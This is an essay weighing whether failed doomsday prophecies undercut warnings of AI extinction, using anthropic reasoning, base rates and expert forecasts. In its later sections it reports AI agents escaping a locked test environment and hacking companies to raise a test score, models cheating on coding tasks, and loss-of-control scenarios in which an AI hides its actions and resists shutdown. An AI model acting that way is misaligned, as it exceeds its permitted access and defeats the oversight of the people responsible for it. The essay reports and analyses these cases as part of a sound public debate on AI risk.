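Part of the dispute is about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. Under the self-indication assumption, a person should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal. Suppose there are 100 worlds where the ten alarms were harmless and 100 where each alarm carried a 20% risk of destroying the world. All of the first group survive, but only about 11 of the second. Someone alive after the tenth alarm therefore has an 11 in 111 chance, or about 10%, of being in a dangerous world, which is the same answer as ordinary updating gives.

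The blogger Scott Alexander, commenting in the forum thread *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), asked whether Thomas was simply applying this assumption. It is a fair question, because many philosophers reject the assumption, but the result doesn't depend on it. Jessica Taylor shows this with a model of the Cold War in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (2023). In the model, a cold war carries either a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction, and half of all possible worlds are of the more dangerous kind. The main rival to self-indication is the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as though they were picked at random from everyone who ever lives in their world. The two assumptions start from different probabilities that the world is dangerous:

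| Assumption | Before learning that the Cold War is over | After learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 50% | 1.1% |
| Self-indication | 43.6% | 1.1% |

The self-indication assumption starts with a lower probability because dangerous worlds tend to contain fewer people. Both assumptions end at 1.1% because survival is 90 times as probable in the safer kind of world (90% compared with 1%).

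Crisford found one set of assumptions under which the anthropic shadow returns. There must be many inhabited planets, and people must compare themselves only with observers at the same stage of history on other planets, leaving out everyone who lived before the disasters. There is no obvious reason to leave those people out, and it is unclear what "the same stage" would mean on a planet with a different past.

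Critics of the anthropic shadow have the better arguments, so people who warn about AI cannot dismiss the record of survival as an illusion. But survival is weak evidence against a small risk, such as the 10% forecast that Mueller mocked. If each of the ten alarms had carried a 1% risk instead of 20%, surviving them all would lower the probability that the alarms were dangerous only from 50% to 47%.

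### Prophecies that would have left witnesses

Even if the anthropic shadow is real, it doesn't excuse every failed prophecy, because many of the predicted events would have left plenty of people to notice them. If the famines forecast in the 1960s had killed hundreds of millions, the survivors would have known the forecasters were right.

*"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy* simulates 100,000 worlds through disasters that kill anything from 2% of the population to all of it, which gives some idea of how many past disasters a selection effect could hide. The average inhabitant's history contains too few disasters that kill everyone. For other disasters the shortfall is "surprisingly small", because populations recover and produce about as many observers as before. When severe disasters also do lasting damage to growth, the worst survivable ones appear in the average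 inhabitant's history at about half their true rate. The simulation gives every world the same risks, so it can't show how survival helps people tell a safe world from a dangerous one, the effect that Thomas says cancels the bias.

Taylor relays a related point from Michael Vassar, that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who rebuilt. If nuclear wars were very likely, most people would therefore live after one and find evidence of it.

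Most of the 2012 prophecy could have come true and left people alive to record it, so this selection effect does not explain its failure. Billions of people would have witnessed a change in human consciousness or a reversal of the magnetic poles. People would also have survived to report the arrival of the galactic ambassadors, who were expected in 1993 but never came. A collision with Nibiru might have left no survivors, but astronomers had ruled it out beforehand, so people could know the prophecy was baseless before 21 December.

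### How alarms get onto the list

Thomas also describes a case where selecting survivors does ruin the evidence. A researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet and observes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This provides almost no evidence about the diet, because the researcher chose people who were still alive. If the researcher had chosen ten people at random in their youth and all had reached 100, the result would be impressive.

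People who compile failed doomsday predictions already know how each prediction turned out, and they pick the ones that failed. Suppose that experts and preachers issue 100 warnings of disaster, and 20 come true. Those 20 are remembered as wars, epidemics and poisonings, and few people remember that they were predicted. The other 80 are listed as foolish panics. By the rule of succession, a critic who sees only the 80 failures would give the next warning a 1/82 chance of coming true, or about 1.2%, while someone who sees all 100 would give it 21/102, or about 21%.

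A single example of a false alarm carries almost no weight, because anyone who looks for one will find it, whether false alarms make up 5% of all alarms or 95%. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. A randomly drawn example would carry slightly more weight, but people rarely choose examples that way when they argue. People who worry about AI also select their examples. They like to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason not to be certain that superhuman AI is impossible, but it doesn't show how often confident dismissals turn out to be wrong.

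Sorting past warnings into successes and failures can be unreliable, as the fear of coffee shows. Kings feared coffee houses because they thought people would plot revolutions in them, and people did, yet sceptics sometimes cite the fear as obviously silly. Other old alarms were also partly right. Weaving machines did put textile workers out of work, and people who can write things down do memorise less poetry than their ancestors did. In each case, the people who raised the alarm were right about a particular effect but wrong, by most modern standards, to think it would ruin society. Such a warning can therefore count as a success or a failure, depending on which part one judges.

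It is just as easy to select warnings that failed. Opponents of gay marriage predicted that it would lead to the legalisation of bestiality, and worried parents predicted that the game *Dungeons & Dragons* would lead children into Satanism. Neither happened. Swapping examples like these will never produce a base rate. To get one, somebody would have to collect warnings without knowing their outcomes, perhaps by taking every prediction of disaster from certain newspapers and scientific journals in certain years. They would also have to decide in advance what counted as coming true and by when. Neither side appears to have such a collection. Counting the disasters that nobody predicted would also be useful, because a society can worry too much about some things and too little about others.

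This objection works against critics who count a broad class of predictions. If James Lewis counts overpopulation and peak oil, neither of which meant that everyone would die, he should in fairness also count correct warnings of war and disease. The objection doesn't work against a critic who counts only predictions of human extinction. None of those has come true, however carefully they are collected, and the critic can fairly treat humanity's survival as evidence. But this class is much smaller, and most of it is religious prophecy.

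### Warnings that people acted on

A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. If a doctor warns a patient about a heart attack, and the patient takes the pills and doesn't have one, nobody counts the warning as a failed prediction.

Will Petillo, in a section he contributed to *Memetic Judo #1*, a guide to answering the argument from failed prophecies, suggests setting aside religious predictions and looking only at those that many relevant experts supported. He comes up with four:

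| Warning | Petillo's verdict |
|---|---|
| Population outgrowing the food supply | False, though not really a prediction of doomsday |
| The hole in the ozone layer | True, but countries cooperated to avert it |
| Climate change | Probably true if nobody had acted, and probably mostly averted |
| Nuclear war | True, but averted so far, with several near misses |

He concludes from this that doomsday warnings with strong expert support usually describe real threats to human existence, and that people are still here because they acted. He acknowledges that the survey is informal, that he wrote the list entirely from memory, and that the verdicts are subjective.

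The conclusion is too strong even if all four verdicts are right. Petillo gives no evidence that ozone loss or climate change would have killed everyone. *"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy* says that estimates of the deaths from an all-out nuclear war are around 70% of the world's population, and that humanity would probably survive one. Petillo's list better supports the weaker claim that experts who warn of great harm are often right about the danger, though four cases recalled by someone who wanted to answer the sceptics can't establish how often those experts are right.

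A more serious difficulty is that anyone can claim a disaster was averted. A believer in the 2012 prophecy could say that mass meditation on the predicted day saved the planet, and no later observation would refute it. Without some way to check such claims, people could use the same excuse for any failed doomsday prediction.

People can check the ozone case because scientists had identified the chemicals that destroy ozone and measured the hole over Antarctica before governments agreed in 1987 to phase those chemicals out. Scientists had also said what would stop the damage, and the amount of those chemicals in the air fell after countries kept the agreement. In 2012, nobody had measured any approaching danger or explained how meditation would deflect a planet.

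The millennium bug, which Gardner listed beside the Maya calendar as a false alarm, is harder to judge. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward to the last second of 1999 to find faults in advance and confirm that they had fixed them. This is good evidence that some of the danger was real. But people often say that countries which did little to prepare also had few problems. If so, the worst predictions were probably exaggerated. However, those countries may have had fewer computers, or used software that engineers elsewhere had already repaired. Settling the matter would require comparing similar systems that did and did not receive repairs.

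Near misses provide another kind of evidence. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* imagines two civilisations threatened by asteroids. One watches the sky and deflects any asteroid on course to hit it. The other does nothing, and is either destroyed or never hit. If it survives, it may think asteroids are less dangerous than the first civilisation does. If both survived, a historian who counted only impacts would find none for either civilisation. Counting the asteroids that needed deflecting would show that the first civilisation's efforts had been worthwhile.

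If people in the example acted on some of the ten alarms, their survival is evidence about the risk that remained after they did. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if they had ignored them because earlier prophecies had failed.

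## How the evidence for AI risk compares with the evidence for 2012

The weak version of the argument from failed prophecies requires adjusting the base rate for specific evidence, which is easiest with odds. After 198 failed prophecies, the rule of succession gives a 0.5% probability that the next one will come true, or odds of 1 to 199. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio of new evidence gives the updated odds.

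Suppose the 199th prophecy is about a comet. A preacher would be about as likely to give the sermon whether or not a comet was coming, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 199. Now suppose that several observatories publish matching orbits that end at the Earth. They would almost certainly do so if the comet were real, and perhaps once in 10,000 times if it were not. The odds become 10,000 to 199, a probability of about 98%. Weaker evidence, with a ratio of 20, would raise the probability from 0.5% to about 9%. Ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent, so ten newspapers that reprint one observatory's orbit count as one piece of evidence.

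The calendar had a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence of a catastrophe, since the Long Count would reach 13.0.0.0.0 whether or not a planet was approaching. The odds then fell close to zero because no planet was visible where Nibiru should have been. Warnings about AI deserve better odds only if they are supported by evidence that the 2012 prophecy lacked.

| | The 2012 prophecy | Warnings of extinction from AI |
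|---|---|---|
| Source of the date | The end of a calendar cycle | Trends in what AI can do, extended with models and judgement |
| Mechanism | A hidden planet, a solar flare or a magnetic reversal, which astronomers could rule out | AI weapons, or loss of control over AI that improves itself; researchers have seen some early steps |
| Relevant experts | Maya scholars and astronomers rejected it | They disagree widely, and many who build AI are worried |
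| Earlier predictions | Those with earlier dates failed | Many about capabilities did well; none about extinction has come due |
| Response to evidence | Believers moved dates after a failure or to fit the calendar | Some forecasters publish revisions in both directions |

### Dates and mechanisms

The best-known dated forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. In its darker ending, AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The group's later model extends a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.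 An update from the AI Futures Project (2026) then moved the forecasts slightly earlier. By November 2026 the group expected an AI that could match a researcher at a leading lab to arrive in 2027, according to Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

The AI forecasters revised their dates, both earlier and later, before those dates arrived and explained why, whereas believers in Nibiru changed its date only after it failed to appear. The AI Futures Project has also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. This is an advantage over 2012, but a modest one, because the dates are for the arrival of powerful AI and don't show whether it would kill anyone.

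Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two ways this could happen. People could use AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure, or they could lose control of the AI itself. In the usual account of losing control, AI helps to build a more capable AI, and so on, until people can no longer understand or contain the result. Such a system would have to plan over long periods, hide its actions, gain access to equipment in the real world and resist attempts to shut it down. Astronomers could dismiss Nibiru by looking for it, whereas researchers can't observe an AI that doesn't exist yet but can test present systems for the abilities it would need.

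The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control. But some early steps toward loss of control have happened. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

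In August, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models, meaning that they pursue aims their makers did not intend, as low, up from very low in February. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, thought the rating was probably right. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or training. Their check was light and relied on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

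In November, with much more access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

The reviews are good evidence against the view that the chatbots of July 2026 were about to kill everyone. They are much weaker evidence about later systems, because a reassurance that depends on limited capabilities weakens as the capabilities grow. Astronomers' reassurances about 2012 did not weaken in this way, because the black hole at the centre of the galaxy was not getting closer.

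### What the experts say

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has estimated 10–20%. Hubinger was worried about future superintelligence, and Gaydio quotes him saying that "the risk from present models is low".

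Two months later Buck Shlegeris, the founder of the safety group Redwood Research, wrote that there was "maybe" a 20% chance of misaligned AI ending normal life within a year. That figure covers death, enslavement and collateral damage such as a major war, so it is broader than an estimate of extinction. Newspapers often list such numbers together, including the 25% chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave of things going "really, really badly".

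Experts disagree widely, even when they answer roughly the same question. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, has put the probability of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives a better idea of opinion beyond the famous names. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel asked experts for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median answers depended on how fast AI progressed up to 2030:

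| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Extinction must be less likely than a catastrophe of this size, so the median expert is much less worried than Hubinger. No comparable panel of astronomers would have given Nibiru a 5% chance.

The largest public statement from inside the companies is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 employees had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison (2026) later gave the number as 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".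 The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they were asking to prepare the means of slowing down, not to slow down now. The request doesn't mention extinction, so it is better evidence that insiders fear the speed of progress than that they expect everyone to die.

How much these opinions should change estimates of the risk depends on how many such warnings there would be if AI were safe. Some critics think there would be plenty, because frightening claims make the product sound powerful. Many people read Hubinger's post as marketing for Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. But Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives", and marketing is unlikely to explain why Coxon resigned.

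Self-selection is a better objection. People who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, where they read the same books and talk to one another, so a thousand signatures are far from a thousand independent observations. Still, the signatures are probably considerably more likely if AI is dangerous than if it is not. AI experts do not agree that AI is safe, whereas physicists agreed that the Large Hadron Collider was safe when a man in Hawaii sued in 2008 to stop it, in case it made a black hole that swallowed the Earth.

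### Track records

Most of the AI predictions that people can already check concern what AI can do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI the most. AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred, and only company leaders tended to be slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of the pace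 it predicted.

Epoch AI, a research group, examined forecasts that 421 people had made for 2025. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Their median forecasts of AI's test scores were mostly close to the actual results. For example, the median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

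The forecasters did worse on AI's effects in the world, though their mistakes weren't all alarmist. They expected three leading companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, about half the true figure, and gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to high, which it did. They also expected the public to be more than three times as concerned about technology as it was.

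Some sceptics have changed their minds. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews criticised the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with its money, for worrying about AI when it could be helping the world's poorest people. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says this was a mistake and that he now trusts the community's predictions much more. He works for a foundation that funds AI safety, so he has an interest in the matter. His evidence also begins with a few people he met at a conference who later did important work, a sample as selective as a list of false alarms. He does mention the Extropians, a group of technological optimists whose predictions went badly wrong.

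Forecasters who have been right about AI capabilities could still be wrong about extinction. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of superhuman AI by 2035 and a 5% chance that it would then kill everyone, which makes a 1% chance of extinction by this route. If this person raises the 20% to 80% because of the forecasters' record on capabilities, the risk rises to 4%, but that record is no reason to change the 5%.

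### Ehrlich's famines and exponential curves

Sceptics also have a better comparison than the Maya calendar. Recht (2026) argues in *The Doom Franchise* that earlier prophets of doom had charts and simulations too. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) supported similar fears with World3, a computer model in which growth led to environmental collapse. Recht, a computer scientist, thinks the numbers made these fears seem more objective than they were. He thinks AI forecasters are doing the same with another exponential curve, in which intelligence keeps growing and everyone dies unless somebody stops it.

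The forecasts in Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* and in *The Limits to Growth* are a much closer reference class for AI risk than the 2012 prophecy, because scientists made them and supported them with data and a mechanism. Ehrlich's date passed without the famine he predicted. *The Limits to Growth*, published in 1972, expected growth to reach its limits within a hundred years, so its deadline is 2072. Neither book predicted human extinction.

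Ehrlich's mistake is the more useful one for judging AI. He correctly predicted that the population would keep growing, and it has risen from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to more than 8 billion, but he was wrong about what would follow because farmers learned to increase food production even faster. Similarly, Todd's figures could all be right and the warnings of extinction still wrong if methods of controlling AI improve quickly enough. There is little sign of that so far. METR's reviewers would have given safeguards more credit if the safeguards had been better.

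Recht also doubts that the successful forecasts deserve much credit. *AI 2027* drew on conversations with engineers and speeches by executives, so he calls such scenarios "design documents, not forecasts". Companies with trillions of dollars are carrying out the plan, which makes their actions easy to predict. This is a fair criticism of the forecasters, but the companies' work also makes powerful AI more likely to arrive. Recht himself says that what technologists want to build "should scare us". He has a deeper political complaint, which follows the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, that putting a risk into numbers hands the decision to technical experts and leaves out everyone else affected. That would be a problem however large or small the risk was.

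### Whether anything could refute the case for doom

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the most prominent case for expecting AI to cause human extinction makes no predictions anyone could test in time. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and their critics say its work will destroy the world. They are criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that current training methods produce AI with strange preferences that nobody can predict, and that a superhuman AI would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

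Barnett and colleagues reply that millions of people use AI every day, in situations unlike those it was trained on, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as weak evidence, because a company that trains a chatbot to seem friendly will get one that seems friendly, whatever its real aims. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings biscuits to the office might likewise be hiding a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without some specific sign of a plot.

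If friendly behaviour is equally probable whether or not an AI has dangerous aims, seeing it doesn't change the odds that the AI has them. But Yudkowsky and Soares also count bad behaviour as evidence for their theory, such as models that cheat on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". If bad behaviour makes their theory more probable, good behaviour must make it at least slightly less probable. Barnett and colleagues add that the bad behaviour is recognisably human, since Hitler was human. But a commenter on the essay pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

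The main disagreement is whether people will get a second chance if a powerful AI turns out to be unsafe. Companies made chatbots much more obedient by releasing them, noticing faults and correcting them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this works only while AI is too weak to kill everyone, and that the first system strong enough to do so must already be safe. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI can sometimes resist control but cannot take over the world. They compare AI in that period to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not wipe out humanity.

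People will be able to observe at least some of the middle period. The escape of OpenAI's agents supports Barnett and colleagues, because the agents did limited damage and people found out. The agents were also trying to raise a test score, and the essay calls this kind of cheating one of the most plausible risks. But AI that automates AI research could make the middle period very short, and the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" want the means to slow that automation.

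The 2012 prophecy was easier to refute than the case for AI doom because anyone alive on 22 December could see that it was false. Narrower warnings about AI are easier to test than the general case. For example, METR could have found that Anthropic's models were already able to cause a catastrophe, but it did not.

### Whether AI warners have cried wolf

The AI equivalent of the boy's false cry of "wolf" would be a prediction of catastrophe by a date that has now passed. Many dated predictions about AI have failed, but the familiar ones are about progress, not catastrophe. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, listed four misses among five settled forecasts in August. They include Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five forecasts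 are too few for a base rate, and none was about extinction. But Hinton and Musk now warn about AI, and these misses are a reason to distrust the dates they give.

The deadlines for other warnings have not yet passed. In 2023 Hinton expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast runs until 2043. Hubinger's ten-year forecast ends in 2036, and Shlegeris's one-year forecast ends in November 2027. One year without the event he forecast would hardly refute Shlegeris. But if he repeated the forecast every year, five such years in a row would have only a one in three chance on his own figures. People would be right to stop listening to him after ten, which would have about a one in nine chance.

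Critics also blame people who warn about AI for claims they did not make. OpenAI delayed the full release of its model GPT-2 in 2019 because it worried about misinformation and other misuse, not because it thought the model might end the world. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training gave no date for a catastrophe. Many readers took *AI 2027* to say that disaster would certainly come that year, a misreading its title invites, but Kokotajlo says in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* that 2027 was only a central estimate.

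The comparison with failed doomsday predictions is fairer when applied to some proposals for regulation. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit organisation, recommended strict rules for models trained with at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, a class it thought could threaten humanity's existence if badly misaligned. Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could already download, had used more than that. The proposal was a precaution rather than a prediction of disaster, but people who saw Llama 2 do no great harm have some reason to doubt the next threshold.
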